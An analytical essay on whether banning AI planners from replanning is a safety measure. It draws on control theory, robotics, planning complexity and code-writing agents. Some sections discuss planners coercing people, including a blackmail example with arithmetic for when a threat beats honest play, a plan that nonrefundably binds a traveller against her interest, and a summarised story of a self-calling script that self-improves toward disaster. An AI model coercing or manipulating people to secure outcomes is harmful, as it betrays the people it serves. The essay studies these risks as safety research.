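If a hidden coin flip decides which of two doors leads out, a fixed plan succeeds half the time. More planning doesn't help, because the planner can't work out how the coin landed. An executor that can look behind the doors always succeeds. With ten such pairs of doors in a row, a fixed plan succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, while the executor that looks still succeeds every time.

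Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a general limit on how much looking can add:

```
ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)
```

The terms have the following meanings:

- X is the state before the controller acts, and X′ is the state afterwards.
- H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the entropy of X, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a state that is known for certain has an entropy of zero.
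- ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) is the uncertainty that the controller removes from the system. ΔH_closed is the amount it removes when it can observe the state, and ΔH_open is the most it can remove when it can't.
- I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the controller's setting C, or how many bits one reveals about the other. In open-loop control it is zero.

Each bit of information that the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

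For the doors, let X be 0 if the executor starts in front of the right door and 1 if it starts in front of the wrong one. The executor can stay or cross to the other door. Without looking, either choice leaves the same uncertainty about whether it ends up at the right door, so ΔH_open = 0. A look provides one bit, which lets the executor cross only when it starts at the wrong door. X′ is then always 0, so ΔH_closed = 1, which is exactly the limit. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate their result with a more abstract version of this case, a single bit that the controller can flip or leave alone.

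The formula also holds for a less reliable look, as Touchette and Lloyd show in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. If the look is wrong 10% of the time, it provides only 0.531 bits. The executor ends up at the wrong door 10% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so it has again removed as much as the limit allows. The paper also specifies that ΔH_open must be the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, because looking changes the distribution that the action works on.

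Some actions remove uncertainty without feedback. Tilting a tray sends a marble to the lowest corner wherever it started, and conformant plans rely on such actions. In other systems, every available action increases uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd simulated one such system, xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ), which is chaotic for many values of r. Near one of their target values, uncertainty about x grows by about half per step on average, so an error of 0.0001 could grow to about a third of the whole range within twenty steps. A controller that measured x and slightly adjusted r kept x close to the target from step 50 to step 150, and the instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off. By their bound, such a controller needs about 0.6 bits of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

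The bound concerns uncertainty rather than success, so an executor that looks and then always picks the wrong door also removes one bit of uncertainty. The original result covers only a single action, but *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports similar results for repeated actions. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that other researchers have extended the original result to convex cost functions, such as the squared distance from a target, which is closer to what most people want from a controller.

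### Checking on a robot

Robot builders have had to deal with unreliable steps from the beginning. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972, pushed boxes between rooms by following plans from a program called STRIPS. In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described a second program that monitored execution. It stored each plan with the conditions that the remaining steps needed. After every action, it looked for the latest point in the plan from which the rest would still work. Shakey could therefore repeat a failed step, skip one that had become unnecessary, or ask for a new plan if no part of the old one would work.

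Inner Monologue, a 2022 system, used a language model as its planner. The model's text input included descriptions of the scene and reports on whether actions had succeeded (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI for Robot Control*). The descriptions came from image-recognition models or a person.

Lima and colleagues built a similar loop around o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. The model could request a summary of the robot's current information about its surroundings, carry out one action, or check for events such as an emergency stop. They tested it on a one-armed indoor robot and, in simulation, on an agricultural robot. In one indoor test, a user asked for any tool that could drive a screw. The model chose a screwdriver and planned a movement that would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. The model detected the stop, waited until the user released it,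 and then picked up a power drill when the user said he preferred that.

Other tests show that a robot with sensors doesn't always use them at the right time. In some runs the robot put a box down without checking that the table had space for it. In a longer task it relied on an old view of the table, and the box fitted only because there was plenty of room. The prompt specified when to check for events, but the model checked irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession. It also couldn't check during an action, so if the agricultural robot's battery ran low just after the robot set off, it kept driving away from its charging station until it finished the trip.

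The same robot could also plan for times when it couldn't look. Its camera was on its arm, so pointing it at a table while holding a full box would spill the contents. When a user asked it to move such a box to table 2, it first inspected table 2, then fetched the box and put it down without looking again. This was safe as long as nobody put anything on the table in the meantime.

Lima and colleagues describe seven experiments but give no success rates, and they did not run the same tasks without feedback. Their tests therefore show how a closed loop can fail, but not how much better it performs than a fixed plan.

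### Robots that act in chunks

Research on imitation learning, in which a robot learns to reproduce demonstrations, comes much closer to that comparison. Such a robot usually predicts a short sequence, or chunk, of movements from its camera images, carries out the first part without looking, and then predicts a new chunk. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, the number of movements in a chunk, from the execution horizon, the number that the robot carries out before it looks again. Researchers can keep the same trained model and change only the execution horizon, which isolates the effect of how often the robot looks.

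Robots often do badly when they look after every movement, do best when they look less often, and get worse again when they hardly look at all. If feedback never hurt, the best execution horizon (the number of movements carried out before looking again) would be one. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) set out to explain this pattern in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They trained models on four simulated tasks, including screwing a leg onto a table and fitting a gear onto a shaft. Each model saw only the two most recent camera frames and predicted 15 movements, then carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again.

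Models that learned from human demonstrations did best with an intermediate horizon on every task. Zeng and colleagues then replaced the human with a program that chose its movements using only what the model could also see. Models trained on the program's demonstrations did best when they took a new observation after every movement or nearly every one, and their success mostly declined as the horizon grew. For the table leg, when Zeng and colleagues made the program behave more like a person by adding pauses and repeated attempts to line up the leg, the intermediate horizon was best again.

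Suppose a person demonstrating the task always waits for a second before gripping the leg. A model that learns from two nearly identical frames can't distinguish the start of the pause from the end, so each time it looks, it may wait a little longer. Zeng and colleagues saw robots repeatedly line up the leg without ever gripping it. In a simulated kitchen, a robot reached for a light switch, changed course towards a knob and collided with something. Carrying out several movements without looking takes the robot past the point where another look would have made it stall or change course.

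This suggests that the robots needed more memory rather than less feedback. When Zeng and colleagues gave the table-leg model 16 or 20 frames, it did best with a horizon of one or two movements. They also tested two delicate tasks on real robots, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag:

| Frames the model sees | Pill, horizon 2 | Pill, horizon 8 | Paper, horizon 2 | Paper, horizon 8 |
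|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so 75% and 90% differ by just three successes. But in both tasks, looking more often hurt the models with two frames and helped those with eight, and this consistency is less likely to be due to chance. The decline from eight frames to twelve may be because a model needs more data to learn from a longer history.

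The gain from looking often was small when Zeng and colleagues compared the best long-memory model with the best two-frame model. After 1,000 demonstrations of the table-leg task by the program with human-like habits, the long-memory model succeeded 93.2% of the time. The two-frame model, which carried out six movements at a time, succeeded 90.6% of the time. Choosing a sensible number of movements to carry out between looks recovered most of what the two-frame model lost by having a shorter memory.

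Earlier researchers had mainly blamed compounding errors. A small mistake takes the robot into a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes a larger mistake, and a robot that makes fewer separate decisions has fewer chances to start this process. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since with only 100 demonstrations, even a model that had learned from the simpler program did best when it carried out four movements at a time. But the effect was slight with 200 or more demonstrations, and extra training on recovering from failures hardly changed the best horizon. They tested this only on the table leg, so compounding errors could matter more in other tasks.

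These results are consistent with the proof that feedback cannot hurt, because that proof is about the best possible policy. A trained model may use its observations badly, and then it can do better with fewer of them. The robots also act without new observations for much shorter periods than an executor with a written plan. Zeng and colleagues put the longest of these periods in leading systems at half a second to a second.

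### How long should a chunk be?

A long chunk becomes riskier when the world is unpredictable. The later movements are planned for where the earlier ones should leave the robot, and random disturbances can take it somewhere else. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) measures this by comparing the movement the robot makes with the one its model would produce from a new observation. The difference tends to grow towards the end of a chunk.

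A short chunk has drawbacks too. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that policies often choose their actions partly at random, so a robot that chooses afresh at every step may move jerkily and inconsistently. It may also spend most of its time waiting. If a robot makes ten movements per second and stops for 0.3 seconds while its model predicts each chunk, 100 movements take 40 seconds with a horizon of one and 13 seconds with a horizon of ten. But delay can't explain the results in Zeng and colleagues' simulations, because the simulated world stood still while the model computed.

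Noisy observations are another reason to look less, at least for an executor that trusts them too much. Suppose the left door is correct 80% of the time and a look gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. An executor that always goes left succeeds 80% of the time, while one that believes every look succeeds only 70% of the time. An ideal executor would take both probabilities into account and still always go left, because even when a look indicates the right-hand door, that door is correct only 37% of the time. The look provides about 0.08 bits of information, but it doesn't improve the ideal executor's success rate because it never changes the best choice.

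The best horizon can also change during a task, and several recent systems adjust it as they go. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) uses the model's internal activity to estimate how far ahead its predictions are reliable. In a demonstration on a real robot, the horizon became shorter when the robot gripped or placed a cube. *PACE* (2026) has the robot look again at points where the predicted movement slows. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) chooses at each step among several predictions made at different moments. The newest prediction uses the latest information, while the older ones help the robot stick to what it was doing. Zeng and colleagues object that adjusting the horizon doesn't solve the underlying problem of short memory, but it could still help a robot whose model is slow.

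The designer of a written plan also has to decide which steps to check. Suppose the payment step of the trip works 80% of the time and the other four steps each work 99% of the time. Without feedback, the trip succeeds about 77% of the time, the same as when every step had a 95% chance. Checking the other four steps and retrying any that fail raises this only to 80%, while doing so for the payment step alone raises it to 92%.

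## Does a ban on replanning make the planner model the world and people more deeply?

A planner can make up for some missing feedback by predicting what will go wrong before execution begins. Suppose the traveller's bank accepts only one of her two cards, and the planner names the right one with probability q. Following a fixed list then gets the flight paid for with probability q. A system that can try the other card after a refusal always succeeds, and needs 2 − q attempts on average. Raising q from 70% to 95% therefore raises the fixed list's success rate by 25 percentage points, but saves the replanning system only a quarter of an attempt on average.

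This suggests that a planner banned from replanning needs a more detailed model of the world. It must foresee whatever could upset its plan, and on most errands much of that depends on people. For example, a hotel clerk may give away a late guest's room, or the traveller may change her mind. If this argument is right, it weakens the case for the ban as a safety measure, because a planner could also use a detailed model of people's reactions to manipulate them.

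At first, a ban on replanning only makes more plans fail. The planner's model of the world and people improves only if developers respond by training or selecting planners whose plans work without revision, and only where prediction is possible. People are partly predictable, so a better model of them could greatly help a planner that gets no feedback.

### Thermostats and fencers

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a water bath whose thermostat gets no information about a cold flask placed in the bath until the water starts to cool. The thermostat then turns on the heater, just as it would for a draught. Its designer doesn't need to know which disturbances will come, or when. Someone writing a heating schedule the night before to replace the thermostat would need to know both, and how much each disturbance would cool the water.

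The thermostat can respond only after the temperature has drifted. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this kind of control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to control that responds to causes. In their example, a cow in a stream of icy air starts to warm itself before its blood has cooled, because its skin senses the cold. Control that responds to causes can be perfect in principle, but they note that the regulator must then model the system more closely. A blind planner is worse off than the cow because it has to predict disturbances it can't sense.

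Conant and Ashby's main theorem supports the argument less than the title of their paper suggests. It shows that the simplest regulator that keeps outcomes as uniform as possible always responds to the same event in the same way. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that such a regulator might respond to every event in the same way, which is hardly evidence that it has a model of anything. A script that follows a fixed list also responds to every event in the same way.

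Ashby also describes a game in which one player picks a disturbance, the other picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. One of his tables has nine disturbances and three responses, and no response gives the same outcome twice. A player who sees each disturbance before responding can keep the number of different outcomes down to five, whereas a player who always makes the same response gets nine. A fixed list of actions is like that unvarying response. But in another of his tables, one unvarying response to five disturbances produces only three outcomes, because the response absorbs some of the variety. Ashby's natural example of such a defence is a tortoise's shell, which works against both bites and blows, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch his opponent. A planner that can't observe disturbances could try to predict each one, or it could look for actions that work against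 many of them.

### How hard is planning without observation?

Computer scientists have measured how much harder planning becomes when the planner doesn't know the starting state and the executor can't observe it. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in classical planning, where the planner knows the starting state and every action has a single outcome. This means that a computer can solve the problem with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, and that no other problem solvable within such a limit is harder. In 1999 Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson studied conformant planning, in which one fixed sequence of steps must reach the goal from every possible starting state. They found it EXPSPACE-complete when the language for describing actions is expressive enough, so the memory required can grow exponentially.

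The difference comes from what each planner has to track. With ten yes-or-no facts about the world, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A classical planner tracks one state at a time, which takes ten bits. A conformant planner tracks the whole set of states the world might be in, and there are more than 10³⁰⁸ such sets.

These results show that planning under uncertainty without observation can take far more computation. They don't show that it requires a deeper model, because in both proofs the planner already has a complete and correct description of what every action does. The results also concern the worst case, and Haslum and Jonsson identified restrictions that bring the complexity of conformant planning back down to PSPACE.

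They also don't compare blind planning with replanning. Classical planning is blind too, but it has no uncertainty for feedback to resolve. Letting the planner write branches for different observations wouldn't make the worst case easier, because a problem in which every observation is the same is still a conformant one, where the plan has to work without any information from observations. A replanning system saves effort because it only has to plan from the situation it is actually in.

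### Tilting the tray

*An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988) studies a flat part dropped into a tray in an unknown orientation. When the tray tilts, the part slides along walls and into corners, which can reduce the number of orientations it might have. For some parts, a fixed sequence of tilts leaves only one possible orientation, without any sensing.

A simplified part shows how this is possible. Suppose it can lie in four orientations, numbered 1 to 4. A "turn" moves it to the next number, and from 4 back to 1. A "bump" moves it from 4 to 1 but has no effect in any other orientation. The following nine actions always leave it in orientation 1:

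| Action | Possible orientations afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bump | 1, 2, 3 |
| Three turns | 4, 1, 2 |
| Bump | 1, 2 |
| Three turns | 4, 1 |
| Bump | 1 |

An executor that could see the part would need at most three turns. The blind plan takes longer, but the planner never has to predict how the part landed. Erdmann and Mason describe such plans as making conditional decisions mechanically instead of by sensing. The bump acts like an "if" statement because it affects the part only when it is in orientation 4.

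The planner does need a model of what its actions do. If a bump fails to move the part one time in ten, and all four starting orientations are equally likely, the plan works only 86% of the time. Doing every bump twice raises this to 98.5%, because a second bump does no harm if the first one worked. Erdmann and Mason's planner used a simple model of sliding, and they report that when a robot arm carried out the plans on a real tray, "sometimes the programs work".

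This kind of planning can also take little computation. *Mechanical Parts Orienting* (Erdmann, Mason and Vanecek, 1993) studied flat-faced solid parts that roll over their edges on a tilting table. Its planner needs time that grows at most with the cube of the number of faces, so a part with twelve faces might take eight times as long as one with six. The number of tilts grows in proportion to the number of faces.

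A trip planner that is not allowed to replan can book a hotel that guarantees the room all night instead of predicting whether the flight will be late. It then needs to know the hotel's rules but can ignore the weather. A ban on replanning might therefore lead a planner to model some things in less detail than an agent that has to decide what to do about a delay.

### The trip to Madrid

When the uncertainty comes from a person, removing it means acting on that person. Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gave an example while discussing how to beat a chess grandmaster. Soares thought the complete plan would be too long to write. If the grandmaster had 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns, the plan would cover about 10⁵⁹ lines of play.

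One commenter wrote that a planner able to predict Magnus Carlsen perfectly would need only a single list of moves, half a page long, instead of all those lines. This supports the argument for deeper modelling, because a model of the opponent replaces the feedback. Another commenter agreed that this could work against an uploaded copy of Carlsen in a sealed simulation, but thought the real Carlsen would be much harder to predict. The planner would also have to predict his mood and his previous games, since his moves depend partly on both. He could also deliberately make the list useless by choosing a reply that he plays in only 1% of games. Even if he didn't, a planner that wants a 90% chance of predicting 40 replies in a row needs a 99.7% chance of getting each one right.

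A different commenter imagined an AI that searches for the plan most likely to work. It tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, and then to come back for another plan. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about an affair he had there, and tries to lose as gracefully as he can. This plan also depends on knowing something about the grandmaster, but knowing one secret requires much less information than knowing how he would reply to every move.

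The second step of the Madrid plan is to ask for a new plan, so the plan isn't open-loop and the planner needs less control over its victim. A planner that sees the board can beat a frightened grandmaster however he chooses to lose. A fixed list of moves might fail after any reply the planner didn't expect, even a bad one, so a planner that can't see the board would have to make him resign at once or play particular moves.

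Suppose the planner correctly predicts each of the grandmaster's replies with probability p, and its list of moves wins if all n predictions are right. Suppose also that a threat makes the grandmaster resign with probability q, and that the planner's objective subtracts a penalty c for threatening anyone. The planner then prefers the threat when q − c is greater than pⁿ.

Take q = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p = 0.98. The threat scores 0.7. A blind list of moves that depends on 17 replies scores 0.71, so the planner plays chess. If the list depends on 18 replies, its score falls to 0.695 and the planner makes the threat instead. If the planner could see the board after every move and so win 99% of its games, it would never use this threat. The ban on replanning makes the threat attractive here by lowering the score for honest play.

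Replanning doesn't remove the problem if there is no penalty for using pressure (c = 0). A planner that only maximises success would then choose a threat that works 99.5% of the time over even a 99% chance of winning at the board. A planner that searches only chess moves can't find such a threat, but without feedback it would lose more games.

Most ways of making people predictable are much more ordinary than blackmail, such as deposits, contracts and appointments, and usually everyone consents to them. The trip planner could pay for the hotel in advance, which suits the traveller because the clerk will then keep her room. It could also buy a nonrefundable ticket when a flexible one costs the same, because she is then less likely to cancel and disrupt the remaining steps. This protects the plan but leaves her worse off, and a planner scored only on completed trips has a reason to do it.

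### What must a capable planner know?

Richens and colleagues ask how much any capable agent must know about its environment. They define a world model narrowly, as estimates of transition probabilities, meaning how likely each state is to follow a given action in a given state. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that someone who sees only the agent's choices can work out every transition probability P with an error of at most

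```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501.

In the proof, the agent faces something like a bet. Suppose the bank accepts each payment with probability 0.7 and the agent will make ten payments. With its first action, the agent must commit to either "at most r payments go through" or "more than r go through". A good agent picks "more than r" when r is 6, because that happens 65% of the time, and "at most r" when r is 7, because that happens 62% of the time. The switch shows that seven is the typical number of successes, so the acceptance probability must be near 0.7. This information can be read from the agent's choices even if nobody built a model into it.

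Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not know the transition probabilities. This doesn't exempt systems that replan after every step, because the theorem depends on the length of the goal rather than on how often the agent checks its results. A travel agent program that checks each result is still arranging a trip with several stages.

The theorem covers a fixed list, since an agent may ignore what it sees, but few lists would perform well enough for the result to be informative. The theorem compares every agent with the best one that can see the state at every step. Suppose that best agent always succeeds at a goal with 50 sub-goals, while a list has a 90% chance of staying on course at each one. The list then succeeds about 0.5% of the time, and the formula allows an error greater than 1, which rules nothing out because an error in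 a probability can't exceed 1.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see their environment imperfectly or choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. At δ = ½, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent receives no useful feedback, so this result is closer to the blind planner's situation.

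Cifuentes finds this somewhat counterintuitive. The result holds because the goals in the proof have no deadline. After choosing its bet, the agent can move at random and will eventually pass through the relevant state often enough to settle the bet, so only the first choice requires knowledge. A planner without feedback could do almost as well by writing down the right bet followed by an extremely long list of random moves. The theorem therefore covers some planners without feedback, but with goals unlike any real errand. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for taking a long time might make the result false. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

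His result counts against the claim that removing feedback always requires a deeper model, because he proves the same limit on the error for an agent that sees everything as for one that sees nothing. An agent without feedback might still know more than this limit requires, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They show that adapting like this takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. A blind planner can adapt only to changes it learns about before it writes the list. But having to write good lists for many different banks, airlines and countries might deepen the planner's model more than the ban on replanning does.

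### How could researchers test this?

The theorems set minimums, so they can't show whether a ban makes a real planner learn more than it otherwise would. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same language model on the same simulated errands. One copy would write complete lists of steps, and the other would act and see the result of each step. After each run, the researchers would need to show the list-writer a full record of what happened, because otherwise the acting copy might forecast better simply from having seen more. They would then ask both copies to forecast events such as a declined card or a clerk giving away a room.

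If the deeper-modelling argument is right, the list-writer should learn to forecast better than the acting agent, but only for events that follow a learnable pattern. If removing uncertainty is easier than predicting events, the list-writer should instead buy more flexible tickets and guaranteed rooms, and forecast no better than the acting agent. Taking those products out of the simulated shops should then improve its forecasts.

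Richens and colleagues' method could also measure what the two copies know. They tried a version of it in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But forecasts of particular events would be easier to interpret, because researchers use "world model" in many ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers learned simulators and video generators, and that people can regard even a policy as containing an implicit world model. By that last standard, both copies would have one from the start.

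The chess arithmetic also suggests a way to test when a planner will put pressure on people. Researchers could add a simulated clerk whose replies are only partly predictable, let both copies bribe him at a fixed cost, and vary how many of his replies an errand depends on. The list-writer should start paying bribes once that number is large enough. The acting copy should have much less reason to, because it can respond to whatever the clerk says.

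## When does a plan with branches or code become a controller?

A planner that can run only once can write down what to do in each case instead of predicting which case will occur. For example, it could add a line to the trip plan that says to take the train if the flight is full. The plan is then conditional, and carrying it out uses feedback. With enough such lines, the plan starts to resemble a controller, the part of a thermostat or an autopilot that keeps turning observations into actions.

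### Growing a tree

A conditional plan has the shape of a tree. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) studied how to choose actions when sensors reveal only part of the situation. They use what they call policy trees, in which each node names an action and has one branch for each possible observation. The executor carries out the action at the top, follows the branch that matches what it observes, and carries out the action at the next node.

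If b different observations can follow each of d steps, the tree has bᵈ paths. Suppose each of the trip's five steps can succeed, fail or time out. The tree then has 3⁵ = 243 paths, and the planner has to choose 121 actions (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) instead of five. With only two possible actions at each node, there would be 2¹²¹ possible trees, or about 2.7 × 10³⁶. Kaelbling and colleagues note that most trees are not the best choice in any situation, so a planner can discard them early.

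Branches can also merge. If the traveller takes the train, her hotel booking is the same whether the flight was full or cancelled, so both branches can share the rest of the plan. The executor then has to store only that she is going by train.

A plan tree with a branch for every possible observation is a policy, so running it is closed-loop execution even if the executor never calls the planner again. *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* (Kaelbling, 1987) does not count a robot as reactive if it blindly follows a plan without checking the effects, but a robot following this tree would count because it uses observations to choose its branches. Without replanning, the planner receives no new observations, but the executor can still use them in any way the planner specified beforehand.

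The line about the train covers only one observation. If the bank declines the card, the executor has no branch to follow and needs a default, such as stopping.

### Can a planner write down every reaction?

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a planner that receives a goal but no starting state, and writes a reaction for each kind of situation it anticipates. The result, called a universal plan, represents every ordinary plan for that goal at once, and the environment determines which part the robot executes.

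Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued in 1989 that such plans would be far too large. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, meaning actions that the robot can carry out immediately. If a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, the plan has to cover 2ⁿ situations. Ginsberg then imagined building the plan as an electronic circuit from simple gates with two inputs each. For a robot that decides only whether to act, his counts are:

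```
possible universal plans:  2^(2^n)
circuits with g gates:     at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)
```

With 20 sensors, there are fewer circuits than plans until the number of gates, g, reaches about 31,000. With 30 sensors, g must reach about 20 million. Most universal plans therefore need circuits whose size grows roughly exponentially with the number of sensors.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same argument would prove vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of a million pixels also needs an absurdly large circuit. Real tasks have structure, and a small circuit can exploit it. Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. His demonstration used 45 blocks, with about 10⁵⁶ possible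 arrangements, and the circuit that chose the actions had 152 gates. Blockhead keeps track of a few marked places, such as the next block to copy, and ignores everything else. If something is on top of a block it needs, it moves the obstruction to the table without identifying it.

Blockhead shows that a plan can be small even when the number of situations is large. Its visual system reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of processing an image, which made its task easier. It also stores the positions of its markers, so its actions don't depend on its current sensor readings alone.

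Another of Ginsberg's examples is harder to answer. Schoppers had described a baby who wanders around moving the blocks, and Ginsberg asked what a person would do after the baby had moved the same block twice. The person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, perhaps depending on whose baby it was. Blockhead can only put one block on another, so it would always respond to the baby by moving another block.

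Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans as a way to save time by using more memory to store reactions in advance. The disagreement was narrower than it first appears, because Ginsberg did not object to planning for likely problems, or even for "vaguely likely" ones. He thought that a robot facing anything less likely must either plan again or be limited to what its designers had foreseen.

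Jonsson and Backstrom later analyzed universal plans more formally in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They showed that a universal plan can be a huge table that the robot searches quickly or a small program that takes a long time to choose each action. A plan that is both small and fast will fail on some solvable problems, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Their small program is a planner. At every step it works out the shortest plan from the current situation and returns only the first action. Like a complete table, it is a function from situations to actions, so it meets the definition of a universal plan. A complete table and a system that replans after every step can therefore behave identically and differ only in when the planning happens.

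Replanning after every step works reliably only if the planner returns the shortest plan. Suppose its plan from Heathrow is to take the coach to Gatwick and fly from there, and its plan from Gatwick is to take the coach to Heathrow and fly from there. Either plan would work if the traveller completed it, but if she replanned after every step, she would travel back and forth between the airports forever. Jonsson and Backstrom prove this with a more abstract example of the same kind.

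### Loops and variables

A planner can avoid writing out the tree by writing a program instead. Here is one for the trip:

```
booked = False
for flight in search_flights():
    if not booked and flight.has_seats:
        booked = pay_for(flight)
if not booked:
    book_train()
book_hotel()
send_itinerary()
```

Suppose the search finds 20 flights. Each time the program tries one, the flight may be full, the bank may decline the payment, or the payment may go through and end the search. Written as a tree, this part of the plan would have 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 paths. The program needs only a few lines because it handles every flight the same way. But its responses are still fixed, so if the card has expired, it will try the card on every flight with free seats, and if the train is full too, it will send an itinerary with no transport.

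Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write programs to control robots. When the instruction was to move right until the robot saw an apple, the model wrote a two-line loop that kept checking for one. A plan with branches but no loops would need a separate branch for seeing the apple on the first check, the second check, and so on without end. On simulated table-top tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a model that wrote its steps in plain language. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback, because code also lets a model state its instructions more exactly.

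Before running a program, Liang and colleagues checked that it didn't import other software or call `exec` or `eval`, two commands that run text as code. But programs could still call functions that used the model. One of their examples moves the red block to the right while it is the leftmost block. To find the leftmost block, the loop calls `parse_obj`, which is itself a program that the model writes in response to the block's description. The main program can therefore be fixed in advance even though the model helps interpret what the robot sees while it runs.

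Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) objected in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* that earlier systems of this kind struggled to adjust to new observations. A loop can respond only in the ways its author thought of. In their system, CodeAct, the model writes a short program, receives its output or error message, and then writes another. The code handles feedback while a program runs, and the model handles it between programs.

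Wang and colleagues tested CodeAct on 82 tasks, most of which needed several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of them by writing code and 53.7% by writing commands as text. It took an average of 5.5 turns with code and 7.7 with text, partly because a single program can apply the same tools to a list of items. The model saw the results after each turn in both conditions, so the experiment shows the advantage of writing code rather than of feedback.

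Later systems have kept and extended this design. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes a successor, ToC, that was more accurate than CodeAct and ran fewer rounds of code. In mini-SWE-agent, the model similarly writes shell commands, each of which can be a small program. To compare prices at 40 hotels, a model in such a system can write a loop that requests each price, stores it in a variable and prints only the cheapest, so the model reads one result instead of 40. Other designs, such as CaMeL, have the model write the whole program before it reads any outside data.

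By 2026, surveys described generated programs much as control engineers describe controllers. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) treats a robot's program as an "executable policy" that maps observations and goals to actions. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) covers programs with branches, feedback loops and calls to outside services, as well as systems that keep generating, running and monitoring code in a closed loop. Both surveys call code a "policy" even though a model may have written it only once.

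### A plan for paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story posted on a forum in 2022, takes a model's ability to write programs one step further. Its narrator has built a language model that answers questions very well but has no memory and no goals of its own. The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short script, which amounts to this:

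```
ideas = ask_model("list ideas for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow")
for idea in ideas:
    code = ask_model("write code that carries out this idea: " + idea)
    run(code)
```

The user reads the script and decides not to run it. The story then describes what could have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed or placed a large number of orders. In the worst case, one of the generated programs detects that nothing is coordinating the others, writes a better version of the script, and starts a self-improvement process that ends in disaster.

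The script would have needed some repairs first. According to the story, the model made up the command for calling itself, since it couldn't know how anyone was running it. The printed script also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so every request for code would have left the idea out.

The story calls even this first script an agent, because it has a stated goal and a small routine to pursue it. But the script runs open-loop at the level of ideas, because its loop never gives the model the results of previous ideas. If the first program buys a million paperclips, the script still prompts the model for code to carry out the second idea. The last line makes the script more than a fixed plan, because it runs whatever code the model has written. That code can look at results, call the model again or replace the script, although the script itself does none of these things.

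The disaster also depends on the model being extremely capable. BabyAGI, which appeared a year later, had a similar structure and even passed its results back to the model, but its original version mostly produced more text. The story is better evidence of what could happen with a script like this than of what probably would.

### Asking the planner again

A plan can undo the ban on replanning with one line: "if anything else happens, ask the planner what to do and follow the new plan." This line covers every observation that the other branches don't, and the planner responds with full knowledge of what has happened. The new plan can contain new steps and end with the same line, so replanning can continue for as long as the task does.

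In the extreme case, the plan is the acting agent's own loop, written out as instructions. A person could read and approve this plan before the run, and the executor would faithfully follow what it received in advance, but the ban would have no effect.

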